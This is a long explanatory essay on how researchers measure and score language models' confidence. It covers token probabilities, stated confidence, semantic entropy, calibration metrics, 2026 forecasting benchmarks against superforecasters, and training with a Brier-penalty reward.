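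For longer answers, researchers have to combine several token probabilities. Suppose an answer has two tokens, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6. Their product, 0.54, is the probability of producing the whole answer. But products shrink as answers get longer, so researchers often average instead. The ordinary average, which Ferdous used, is 0.75. The geometric mean, which is equivalent to Cacioli's adjustment for length, is √0.54, or about 0.73. Researchers use names like "token probability" or "internal confidence" for all three figures, though only the product is the probability of a particular event.

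A reasoning model writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering, so when researchers measure its answer frequency, each run includes a new chain. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a way to get a stated probability from the same runs by averaging the confidence stated in those that gave the most common answer. Suppose four runs answer "Fincher", with stated confidences of 95, 90, 90 and 85, and a fifth answers "Soderbergh" with 70. The answer frequency for Fincher is 80%, but the averaged stated probability is 90% because it leaves out the fifth run.

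### From token probabilities to a credence

Keeling and Street use the name "bridge principles" for rules that turn token probabilities into a credence, such as the three ways of counting "Yes" in the first section. Suppose a model reads "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and gives its possible next tokens these probabilities:

| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.55 |
| Synonyms of "Yes", such as "Sure" | 0.15 |
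| "No" and its synonyms | 0.14 |
| "Probably" | 0.12 |
| Anything else, such as "triangle" | 0.04 |

The simple bridge principle equates the model's credence with the probability of "Yes", which is 0.55. This can't be right, because "Sure" affirms the claim just as much. If further training taught the model to write "Yes" wherever it used to write "Sure", its credence under the simple principle would rise to 0.70, although only its choice of word had changed.

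The additive bridge principle includes the synonyms' probabilities, so it gives 0.70 from the start. If we also add up the probabilities of the denials, the model's credence that Fincher did not direct the film is 0.14. The two credences sum to 0.84 instead of 1 because the model assigns the other 0.16 to tokens that neither affirm nor deny the claim.

The normalised bridge principle ignores those tokens:

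$$c(X) = \frac{p(\text{affirmations})}{p(\text{affirmations}) + p(\text{denials})} = \frac{0.70}{0.70 + 0.14} \approx 0.83.$$

The two credences now sum to 1. But the principle discards "Probably" along with "triangle", and Keeling and Street object to this. Suppose a second model gives affirmations 0.30, denials 0.06 and "Probably" 0.60. Its normalised credence is 0.30/0.36, which is also 0.83. The principle therefore gives the same credence to a model that usually answers "Yes" and one that usually hedges.

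"Probably" can be given a value of its own, but the result then depends on how much confidence each word expresses, which the token probabilities don't determine. If "Yes" expresses a credence of 1, "Probably" 0.75 and "No" 0, the average over the meaningful tokens in the table is (0.70 + 0.12 × 0.75)/0.96, or about 0.82. But people say "Yes" when they are far from certain. If "Yes" expresses 0.9 and "No" 0.1, the average falls to 0.76.

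Even a principle that solved this would have to specify one wording of the question, because rewording it changes the probabilities. If the model can answer in full sentences, there is also no limit to the ways it can affirm the claim.

Multiple-choice tests have the same problem. Applying softmax to the four answer letters applies the normalised principle to letters instead of "Yes" and "No". The format is convenient for comparing models because it keeps hedged answers out of the calculation, but that doesn't give us a reason to regard the result as a credence.

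### Chance in reports and answers

Keeling and Street object that, because stated probabilities are sampled text, luck partly determines whether a single reply matches the model's credence, if it has one. They think a large set of replies might be a better guide. If 95% is the most common of 100 replies and nearly all the others lie between 93% and 97%, then 95% is a reasonable estimate of the credence. A person with a stable opinion would probably produce a similar spread.

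Cacioli avoided random variation by setting the temperature to zero, so that the program always took the most probable token. This makes a study repeatable, but it can hide how probable the other answers were. A model with a 51% chance of writing "95" and a 49% chance of writing "60" would write "95" every time.

The lack of a mechanism linking answer frequencies to credences is a more serious problem than the effect of sampling settings. A person who is 80% sure that Fincher directed *Fight Club* answers "yes" every time she is asked, not four times out of five. So it isn't clear why an 80% credence should produce an 80% answer frequency in a model, and any training that rewards right answers pushes the model towards always giving the more likely answer, as she does.

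Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, asked Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model from 2025, each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times at temperature 0.7. The model was right all ten times on 48.2% of the questions, never right on 36.5%, and sometimes right on only 15.4%. It seems more likely that answer frequencies detect mild doubt poorly, at least in this model and at this temperature, than that they match the model's credences in the right answers, which would mean it was hardly ever mildly doubtful about anything.

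### Grouping answers by meaning

Models also give different probabilities to answers that mean the same thing. In an example from *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had to name the type of lens that is thicker at the edges than in the middle. It gave "Concave" a likelihood of 0.82 and "Concave lens" a likelihood of 0.59.

Kuhn and colleagues addressed this in 2023 with a measure called semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues developed further in 2024. The researcher samples several answers to a question. A second model, trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, sorts them into groups with the same meaning. The researcher estimates each group's probability $p(g)$, either by counting its members or by adding up the probabilities of the distinct answers in it, and then calculates how spread out the groups are:

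$$H = -\sum_g p(g) \ln p(g).$$

A model asked "Who directed Fight Club?" ten times might answer "David Fincher" four times, "Fincher" three times, "It was David Fincher" once and "Steven Soderbergh" twice. If we treat the four wordings as different answers, the entropy is 1.28, which suggests a lot of uncertainty. If we group them by meaning, there are eight answers for Fincher and two for Soderbergh, and the entropy drops to 0.50. If all ten had named Fincher, the grouped entropy would be zero.

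Both teams found that semantic entropy was better than raw token probabilities at flagging invented answers. It combines whole sentences that mean the same thing, as the additive principle does with "Yes" and "Sure". But it groups only answers, not questions, so rewording a question can still change the result. It also measures disagreement among the answers rather than confidence in any one of them, so two votes for Fincher and eight for Soderbergh would also have an entropy of 0.50. A model that makes the same mistake ten times gets a score of zero, as does a model that is right ten times.

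### Whether stated confidence follows the other numbers

In small models, stated confidence often barely changes from question to question, though it would rise and fall with answer probability if the two measured the same thing. Cacioli gave 524 trivia questions to seven instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, released in 2024 and early 2025. On average, the models stated a confidence of 95% or more in 91.7% of their readable replies, with individual models ranging from 72.4% to 96.8%. Two models never stated a confidence below 50% across more than 500 questions. Token probabilities were almost no help in predicting which number a model would write.

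Harder questions still received lower stated confidence when Cacioli averaged it across the seven models (a correlation of 0.50 between ease and confidence). The rare replies below the ceiling therefore carry some information, but it's of little use for judging an individual answer when nine out of ten replies look the same.

Zhang and colleagues compared stated confidence with answer probability in 30 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Within a given combination of task, model and prompt, the correlation between the two averaged only 0.135. When they first averaged each measure over all the questions in each combination, the correlation between those averages was 0.48. So a model that states high confidence on a whole task also tends to have high answer probabilities on that task, but this is little evidence that it can identify which of its answers are doubtful. Among instruction-tuned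 models, even the correlation between averages disappeared (−0.005).

Ghosh and colleagues encountered the same problem. The correlation between stated confidence and their activation readout rose from near zero to 0.83 after they calibrated the signals separately for each model and task. They attribute most of the rise to differences in difficulty between the tasks. Someone who saw only the 0.83 might conclude that the two signals were nearly interchangeable.

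Ferdous found a similar gap in models that read images. He showed Qwen2-VL-2B, a model from 2024, 100 photographs of food and asked it to choose the right dish from four options. He then repeated the test with the photographs blurred, compressed, tilted, darkened or otherwise degraded. The average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions. On the darkest photographs, accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, but the average stated confidence was still 0.87.

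The model's token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones far better in most other conditions. Some of the most striking results rest on very few errors, though, since 99% accuracy on 100 photographs means one error. The heavily blurred photographs, with seven errors, are slightly better evidence, and they also showed a large advantage. But token probability also failed in the dark, where it dropped by only 0.057, so it can't simply reflect what the model is able to see.

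Kumaran's experiment suggests what stated confidence might measure instead. A model first answered a question and rated its confidence. In a separate later step, it saw its answer again and decided whether to give it to an imaginary user or reply "I don't know". The models were Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B with its reasoning mode switched off.

Kumaran measured how well each signal predicted whether the model would later give or withhold an answer. The score was how often the signal ranked a randomly chosen answer that the model gave above one that it withheld, so 0.5 is chance. He used the same method to score how well each signal predicted correctness, comparing right answers with wrong ones. Numerical confidence predicted the later decision better than it predicted correctness, by a median of 0.20. The difference was 0.13 for confidence phrases and 0.02 for answer probability.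 After he removed the part of stated confidence shared with answer probability, the remainder still predicted the decision but barely predicted correctness.

He concludes that stated confidence mostly reflects the model's readiness to commit to its answer. This is a problem for users who treat it as the probability that the answer is right. The finding counts less clearly against the idea that models report credences, because a credence is supposed to guide action, and a person's misplaced confidence also predicts which answers she will stand by.

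### Changing the format and the tone

A credence shouldn't depend on whether someone asks for a number or a word. Ghosh and colleagues asked their Qwen2.5 models about the same questions in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing. They decided beforehand that the formats had to correlate at 0.60 or more to count as measuring one stable property. The correlation was 0.13 between numbers and labels, 0.25 between labels and choices, and −0.07 between numbers and choices.

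These results are far from 0.60, but they don't prove that the models had three unrelated opinions. Of the 15,000 numerical replies, 13,121 were 90 or higher. Replies bunched so close to the top of the scale would correlate poorly with any other measure, even if the models had definite opinions. The larger models might do better with a format that spread out their replies.

Cacioli tried a ten-phrase scale, hoping to get more varied replies. Five of the seven models, which had answered most of the trivia questions correctly in the numerical version, now answered fewer than 5% correctly. The prompt may have caused the drop, because it included an instruction to classify confidence in "the answer above" when there was no answer above, and no instruction to answer the question. Llama 3.1 8B still got 65.2% right among its readable replies, but fewer than a third of its replies were readable.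 This result is better evidence about how fragile small models are than about verbal scales in general.

Zhang and colleagues put criticism, approval or irrelevant text before the question. All three raised the models' stated confidence and weakened its correlation with answer probability. Telling the models to report the probabilities in their final layer didn't significantly help.

The examples in a prompt can also affect stated confidence. When Zhang and colleagues included sample answers that all had the same confidence score, the models' scores tended to bunch together, whereas slightly different sample scores preserved more variation. Ferdous also used sample answers with Qwen2-VL and acknowledges that his prompt may partly explain why its stated confidence was so constant. Asking for confidence does not seem to disturb what it is meant to measure, since Zhang and colleagues found that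 it didn't change the accuracy of the models' answers.

A model that expresses confidence in words instead of numbers must also match its expressions to the strength of its evidence. Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen (2025), in *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models*, tested this with controlled stories and found that models' use of such expressions was limited and not robust. A model's "probably" might therefore misrepresent its evidence because the model uses the word badly.

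### Answers that give way when the context changes

A model can give the same answer every time it is sampled and still be easily led to change it. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 995 questions that Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, a 2025 model, had answered correctly in all 30 samples. When they added misleading material to the prompt, accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. For example, the model consistently named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but switched to Jacob Palis when shown messages in which other agents agreed on Palis.

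Xu and colleagues suspected that answers were more secure when the model also knew related facts, such as other details of Viana's career. They built a set of 2,000 facts, each with about eight neighbouring facts, and gave each one a score for neighbourhood consistency. If the model answers the main question correctly with frequency $p_0$ and the $m$ neighbouring questions with frequencies $p_1, \dots, p_m$, the score is

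$$S = p_0 \times (p_1 p_2 \cdots p_m)^{1/m}.$$

Suppose the model always gets the main question right and gets four neighbouring questions right with frequencies of 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. The score is $0.144^{1/4}$, or about 0.62. The plain answer frequency for the main question is 1.0 regardless of the neighbours.

The main experiments used facts that each model had answered correctly every time. With a single piece of interference, Qwen3's accuracy fell by 28.8% on roughly the third of these facts with the lowest neighbourhood scores and by 17.6% on the third with the highest. Both falls are much smaller than in the first test, so 33.8% shouldn't be taken as typical. But the difference between the groups appeared in all four models tested, which shows that facts a model answers correctly equally often can differ in how well those answers withstand interference.

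Changing an answer can be reasonable when several colleagues confidently name someone else, because what they say is evidence. But accuracy also fell when the added text contained only true statements about a similar but irrelevant person, especially when the neighbourhood score was low. If the right answer was Newton, for example, the model might read correct facts about Leibniz, which give it no reason to change its answer.

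A single agent that gave the right answer made the target model markedly more likely to resist the others, as a single ally did for people in the psychologist Solomon Asch's conformity experiments. Asking a model to reconsider its answer in a second turn also helped, reducing the fall for Qwen3's weaker group from 28.8% to 16.0%. Prompting a model to reason step by step helped less reliably, and increased the fall for Qwen2.5-32B's weaker facts from 25.7% to 31.6%.

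### Larger models, reasoning models and training

Larger models show some of these failures less. *Calibration Is Not Enough* reports that their stated confidence was more stable across differently worded requests for it. Zhang and colleagues found that stated confidence and answer probability agreed better in larger base models, but not in larger instruction-tuned models, which are the kind people use. Large models can also still give confidence scores at the ceiling. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, more than 98% of the numerical confidence scores from Gemma 4 31B were exactly 100. Xu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that the gap between facts with strong and weak neighbourhoods did not clearly narrow as size increased.

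The evidence on reasoning is mixed. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the reasoning version of Qwen3 resisted interference better than the ordinary version, with falls of 22.6% for its weaker facts and 11.3% for its stronger ones. The reasoning version also declined to answer more often when its neighbourhood score was low, which looks like a sensible response to shaky knowledge. But Kumaran found that stated confidence was still more closely tied to commitment than to correctness in four reasoning models, including a preview of Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2 in thinking mode.

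Reasoning can make answer frequencies harder to interpret. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compared the same models with reasoning on and off, changing nothing else, over 74,944 samples. With reasoning on, wrong answers were more concentrated, so repeated runs could agree on a mistake. In an example from *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), Emily moves a logbook from an aircraft's passenger cabin to the cockpit, and the model has to work out where Charles would look for it. QwQ-32B gave a short argument and the wrong answer every time, for a consistency score of 1.000. A smaller DeepSeek model reached the right answer, the passenger cabin, through long, meandering reasoning and scored 0.535.

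That is only one puzzle, but agreement among answers can mislead in stronger models too. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that a frontier model was wrong on 48% of the difficult science questions where at least 80% of its answers agreed. The model often repeated these errors under different prompts, so an answer that stays the same when the wording changes may still be wrong.

Direct training has produced the largest improvement in stated confidence, though so far only in a very small model. Cacioli trained Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence based on how often it had been right in ten attempts at a question. His planned version failed because he had kept only the questions where the model's most common answer was correct, which removed nearly all the examples of low confidence. After he put the other questions back, the share of replies at the top of the confidence scale fell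 from 97.7% to 49.8%, and the stated confidence became informative on new questions. A control model trained on shuffled confidence values didn't improve, so learning the format alone doesn't explain the change.

This second version was exploratory. The trained model used almost only two numbers, 5% and 95%, roughly as expected, since its answer frequencies rarely fell in between. It also answered fewer trivia questions correctly than before, 49.7% against 57.2%, so the training had changed its answers as well as its reports about them.

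## Scoring AI probabilities against what turns out to be true

When a model's stated probability, answer probability and answer frequency disagree, researchers can test which is most accurate by comparing them with known answers or, for forecasts, with later events.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy at every level. To measure this, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with larger bins counting for more:

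$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|,$$

where $n_m$ of the $N$ answers fall in bin $m$. Take a model that answers 100 questions. It gives 95% to 60 of its answers, of which 48 are right (80%), and 65% to the other 40, of which 24 are right (60%). The gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

AUROC, the usual measure of discrimination and the ranking score that Kumaran used, is the chance that a random right answer has a higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. The model above gets 0.62, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so replacing 95% with 80% and 65% with 60% would leave it at 0.62 but reduce the ECE to zero. A user with a record of the model's past answers can make that correction herself, but it won't fix poor discrimination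 because it doesn't tell her which answers are wrong.

A forecaster can be calibrated and know almost nothing. If half of some set of events happen, a forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated. So is one who always says either 90% or 10% and is right nine times in ten, though her forecasts are far more useful. The Brier score distinguishes them. It is the average squared difference between the probability $q_i$ and the outcome $a_i$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not:

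$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (q_i - a_i)^2.$$

Lower is better. The first forecaster scores 0.5² = 0.25 whatever happens. The second scores 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09.

Better information can make calibration look worse. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals. One forecaster gives each cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope and is perfectly calibrated, because one of the 100 does. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners and about 0.5% to everyone else, and one of the five wins. Her ECE is about 0.01 instead of 0, because 20% of her 10% forecasts came true, but her Brier score is better, at 0.0085 against 0.0099.

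Brier scores depend on the questions, so scores from different sets of questions aren't comparable. Someone who knows only that a kind of event happens with frequency $b$, and always forecasts $b$, scores $b(1-b)$ on average. That is 0.25 for coin flips but 0.0475 for events that happen 5% of the time. A score of 0.05 could therefore reflect great skill on one set of questions and none on another.

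### Why the Brier score is proper

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that an agent does best, by its own expectation, by reporting its actual credence. If its credence in rain is 0.7 and it reports 0.7, it expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If it exaggerates and reports 0.9, it expects 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25. For any credence $p$ and report $q$,

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

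The agent's report can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when the report equals the credence.

Some natural alternatives lack this property. If the penalty were the distance between the report and the outcome, the same agent would expect a penalty of 0.42 from reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 from reporting 1, so it would do best to claim certainty. Accuracy only records whether a forecast was on the right side of 50%, so it treats 51% and 99% alike. The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is proper, and it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. Giving 99% to something false gets a penalty of 4.6, whereas the Brier penalty can't exceed 1.

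A proper score gives an agent a reason to report honestly only if the agent is trying to get a good average score. A chatbot may have no such aim when someone asks it for a percentage. But developers can supply the incentive in training. Pre-training already does so for next-token predictions, because its standard loss is the logarithmic score of those predictions.

### Results before 2025

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found that large language models' answer probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. The same year, Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3 to state probabilities that its answers to arithmetic problems were correct, and these remained moderately calibrated on new kinds of problems. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that the base model's answer probabilities were well calibrated on a multiple-choice test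 and that post-training made their calibration clearly worse.

Stated confidence was a poor guide to accuracy in the assistants that people used. Pawitan and Holmes (2024), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, gave three 2024 models 250 problems about whether an argument was logically valid. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo gave a confidence of 100 for every answer, while Mistral Large 2 gave 100 for 79% of its answers and 95 for the rest. Their accuracy was between 62% and 70%. A model that always gives 100 has an ECE equal to its error rate, here at least 0.30, and no discrimination. GPT-4o's confidence was more informative on questions about causes, where it was right 80% of the time when it gave 95 or more and 60% of the time otherwise.

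### Calibration in base models and after post-training

Nakkiran and colleagues tested answer frequencies on open-ended questions, grouping answers by meaning. They call a model semantically calibrated if, among questions where it gives its most common answer 70% of the time, that answer is right 70% of the time. They ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia and mathematics questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or a sentence, and small models did about as well as large ones.

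This is surprising, because nothing in pre-training mentions the meaning of whole answers. Nakkiran and colleagues explain it by looking at what a miscalibrated model could gain. Suppose that when a model's main answer has a frequency of 70%, it is right only 60% of the time. Its average logarithmic loss from choosing between that answer and the rest is

$$-(0.6 \ln 0.7 + 0.4 \ln 0.3) \approx 0.696.$$

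If the model shifted probability away from every wording of its main answer until those wordings totaled 60%, the loss would fall to 0.673. Pre-training favors any change that lowers the loss, so it should already have made a correction this simple. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no correction of this kind would reduce its loss. It is an assumption, though a plausible one, that pre-training finds the easy corrections.

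The correction is easy only if the model can predict, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to give each answer. It probably can for "What is the capital of France?", but it usually can't for a long mathematics problem that it solves step by step, so the theory no longer predicts calibration there. In the experiments, base models became underconfident on mathematics when they reasoned first. Their most common answer was nearly always right, but many of the 50 attempts went wrong in different ways, so the frequency of that answer was well below 100%.

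Post-training can also break the mechanism, because reinforcement learning and preference training don't use a proper loss. Many of the post-trained models were overconfident. These findings partly answer the complaint that nobody has explained why answer frequencies should track confidence, because they explain why the frequencies match *accuracy* in base models that answer directly. They don't show that the frequencies match credences, and they don't cover the assistants and reasoning models that most people use.

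### Two kinds of confidence in financial news

Poorly calibrated probabilities can still be useful if they help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Chen, Didisheim and Somoza (2026), in *Out of the Black Box*, asked GPT-4o whether each of 100,000 news items was good or bad for a company's share price, and compared its answers with the share's movement on the same day. They calculated a confidence for each answer from the answer probabilities. GPT-4o was right in 64.7% of the fifth of cases with the highest confidence and in about 51% of the lowest fifth, which is barely better than chance.

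They then simulated a strategy that bought shares after good overnight news and bet against shares after bad news. They measured it by its Sharpe ratio, the average return above that of a safe investment divided by how much the returns fluctuate. The ratio was 4.24 for all the predictions, 5.15 for those with high answer probability and −0.39 for the rest. Selecting by stated confidence gave a significantly lower ratio than using every prediction. The gains came largely from small, rarely traded companies, so an investor might not be able to collect them all, but this doesn't affect the comparison between answer probability and stated confidence.

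The rank correlation between the two signals was 0.74, far higher than in the small models of the previous section, but only one signal was useful for trading. One reason may be that GPT-4o generates its confidence figure after its answer, and the answer affects the figure. Chen and colleagues asked the same question about the same news item many times, so that the answer was sometimes "positive" and sometimes "negative" by chance. The stated confidence was 0.034 higher on average after "positive", a difference that can't reflect the strength of the evidence because the news was the same each time.

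Their test measures discrimination. It uses only the ranking of the answer probabilities because, as they acknowledge, models tend to produce probabilities that are too extreme.

### Leaked answers in tests of forecasting

Forecasting looks like a cleaner test of a model's probabilities than trivia, because the outcome of a future event can't be in the model's training data. But events can take months or years to resolve, so researchers often run backtests, in which they ask a model about past events that happened after its training data ends. Paleka and colleagues describe several ways the answers can leak into these tests.

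The choice of questions can reveal the answers. Suppose a tester in 2025 asks a model, as if it were 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth II will live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the tester already knows the answer, it must be "no". The model can deduce this without knowing anything about her health. At least 3.8% of the questions in a data set that Halawi and colleagues assembled in 2024 had this sort of flaw, as did at least 10% of those in another data set from 2025.

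Search engines can also leak information from after the date on which a forecast is supposedly made. Forecasting systems usually look up news, and testers restrict the search to pages from before that date. But websites update old pages without changing the listed date, and today's search engines rank old pages by what people care about now. A search for "wuhan" limited to the period before December 2018 prominently returned the city's virology institute, which became widely known only with the COVID-19 pandemic.

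Stated training cutoffs are also unreliable. GPT-4o's was October 2023, and when asked directly, it failed to identify any meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When the prompt gave its cutoff as November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. Paleka and colleagues admit that this might have been a guess, since newspapers in October were already discussing a visit. They recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using only events after the model's release.

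A high answer probability can be a warning sign that the model has memorised the outcome. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o was more confident when it correctly recalled past share returns. Memorised outcomes should therefore have raised its confidence in news from before its cutoff. They found no significant difference in confidence between the year before the cutoff and the year after, which makes leakage of memorised outcomes a less likely explanation for their results.

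### The forecasting record in 2026

Live tests avoid these leaks by asking about events that haven't happened yet. One example is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs and continually updates. The research organisation Epoch AI notes that using future events removes the risk of contamination from this test. Some of its questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events. A program generates the others from databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflicts.

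The human standard is a group of superforecasters, people with the best records in earlier forecasting studies. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study which found that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as well 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that superforecasters still led on both types of question when the institute introduced a new scoring scale in March 2026.

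AI systems caught up with superforecasters on the database questions in May. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. The best came from Cassi AI, followed by entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several language models and has another model weigh their reasoning. Because this whole procedure produces the final probability, it would be odd to call it the credence of any one network.

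"Indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". The test measured how surprising the observed gap would be if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, and gave a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi and about 0.15 for the others. Values like 0.15 could also arise if the superforecasters were somewhat better. The institute last collected superforecasts in 2024 and uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with forecasts on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human baseline has been frozen for two years. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the matter, but the institute also says the comparison grows less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round of superforecasts for autumn 2026.

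Entrants are given the market's current price on market questions, so their results on those questions need careful reading. Dominus (2026) recalculated the scores of the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 scored worse than they would have by copying the price. After Dominus allowed for the number of tests, none reliably beat the price, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. Cassi's lead over the superforecasters on these questions might reflect good judgment, or it might come from departing from the price less often.

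Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares AI systems with a paid team of professional forecasters. When Metaculus (2026) launched its FutureEval benchmark in February, it projected that AI systems might overtake the professionals by mid-2027. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores of a team of the best bots against the professionals. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means that the professionals did better.

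| Season | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). But four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so the result also depends heavily on which bots are on the team.

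On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of human and AI entrants. Jeffrey Liang estimates that he built the winner in less than 150 hours. Hindustan Times points out that the human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best and that the questions covered only four months. Forecasts also earned more points the longer they stayed close to the truth, which probably favours a program that can follow the news continuously.

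A tournament win is weaker evidence than a good average score. Paleka and colleagues describe a contest in which many questions depend on one election, where each candidate has an even chance. If the election settles all of them, an honest forecaster says 50% each time and scores 0.25. A gambler who picks a winner and answers every question with certainty scores either 0 or 1. Her expected score is 0.50, which is twice as bad, but half the time she beats everyone who was honest. Proper scoring therefore rewards honesty in forecasters who want a good average score, but not in those who want to come first. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, likewise compares recent tournament wins to exhibition results. He nevertheless thinks that AI systems are now close to the best humans, which he did not think a year earlier.

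Conditional questions, such as how likely a market crash is if a particular party wins an election, remain harder for AI systems. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, written in November 2026, reports that they did markedly worse on these in a test about a year earlier. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute thought AI systems were still behind top superforecasters.

These results show that the best systems' probabilities for near-term public events are now about as accurate as those of expert humans. They aren't evidence that an ordinary chatbot's "95%" is reliable. The leading entries are purpose-built, and good forecasts of elections and oil prices don't show that a model assigns lower probabilities to its own answers when they are wrong.

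### Training models to give calibrated reports

If ordinary reinforcement learning encourages overconfidence because it rewards only right answers, an obvious remedy is to reward honest confidence as well. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model write its reasoning, an answer and a confidence $q$, and gave it the reward

$$R = a - (q - a)^2,$$

where $a$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This is the usual point for a right answer minus the Brier penalty.

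One might worry that a model could score well by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence, which incurs no penalty. But if an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The best report is $q = p$, which earns $p^2$ on average. An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.64, one with a 50% chance earns 0.25 and a certainly wrong one earns 0, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. A logarithmic penalty doesn't guarantee this. A 50% answer with an honest report would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, and the model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer and report a probability of 0.

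Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model from 2024, on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions to give the model good reason to be unsure. They also trained a second copy with the ordinary reward, and a separate network to estimate whether that copy's answers were right.

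| Source of the confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | ECE on other kinds of question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary reward, with a separate network | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The model with the ordinary reward scored almost exactly as it would have by stating 100% every time. With an error rate of 37%, that would give an ECE and a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. Adding the Brier penalty nearly eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

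Most of the improvement was in calibration. A model that was right 62.1% of the time and always stated 62% would have a Brier score of about 0.24, not much worse than the new-reward model's 0.21. The new-reward model's discrimination was also slightly worse than that of the ordinary-reward model's answer probabilities, which had an AUROC of 0.72 but an ECE of 0.36. On six other sets of questions, the new reward led to roughly half the calibration error of the ordinary one, but the error was still 0.21, so a user who relied on the calibration measured in training would have been badly misled about mathematics or trivia.

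### Calibration by imitation

Lin and colleagues warned that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating calibrated people, and Paleka and colleagues raise a practical version of this problem. People may have been betting on a question and explaining their reasoning in public for years before a researcher puts it to a model. Its training data or search results may include those forecasts, so if the model matches human accuracy, it may simply have copied them.

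Imitation is a less convincing explanation of a model's calibration when the model is rating its own answers. A calibrated person says "90%" on the kinds of questions she gets right 90% of the time. A model that copied her numbers but got only 60% of those questions right would be overconfident. A calibrated model's numbers have to match how often the model itself is right, which no human author was describing.

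Even then, the numbers may not express the model's credences. The separate network in the Damani experiment learned to estimate whether another model's answers were right, and it was nearly as well calibrated as the model that rated itself, but its estimates were not the other model's credences. A single model might rate its own answers in the same way, learning that it usually gets questions with missing paragraphs wrong and writing a low number whenever it meets one. Whether that counts as doubt depends on what else the internal state behind the number does, and we can't determine that from a score.

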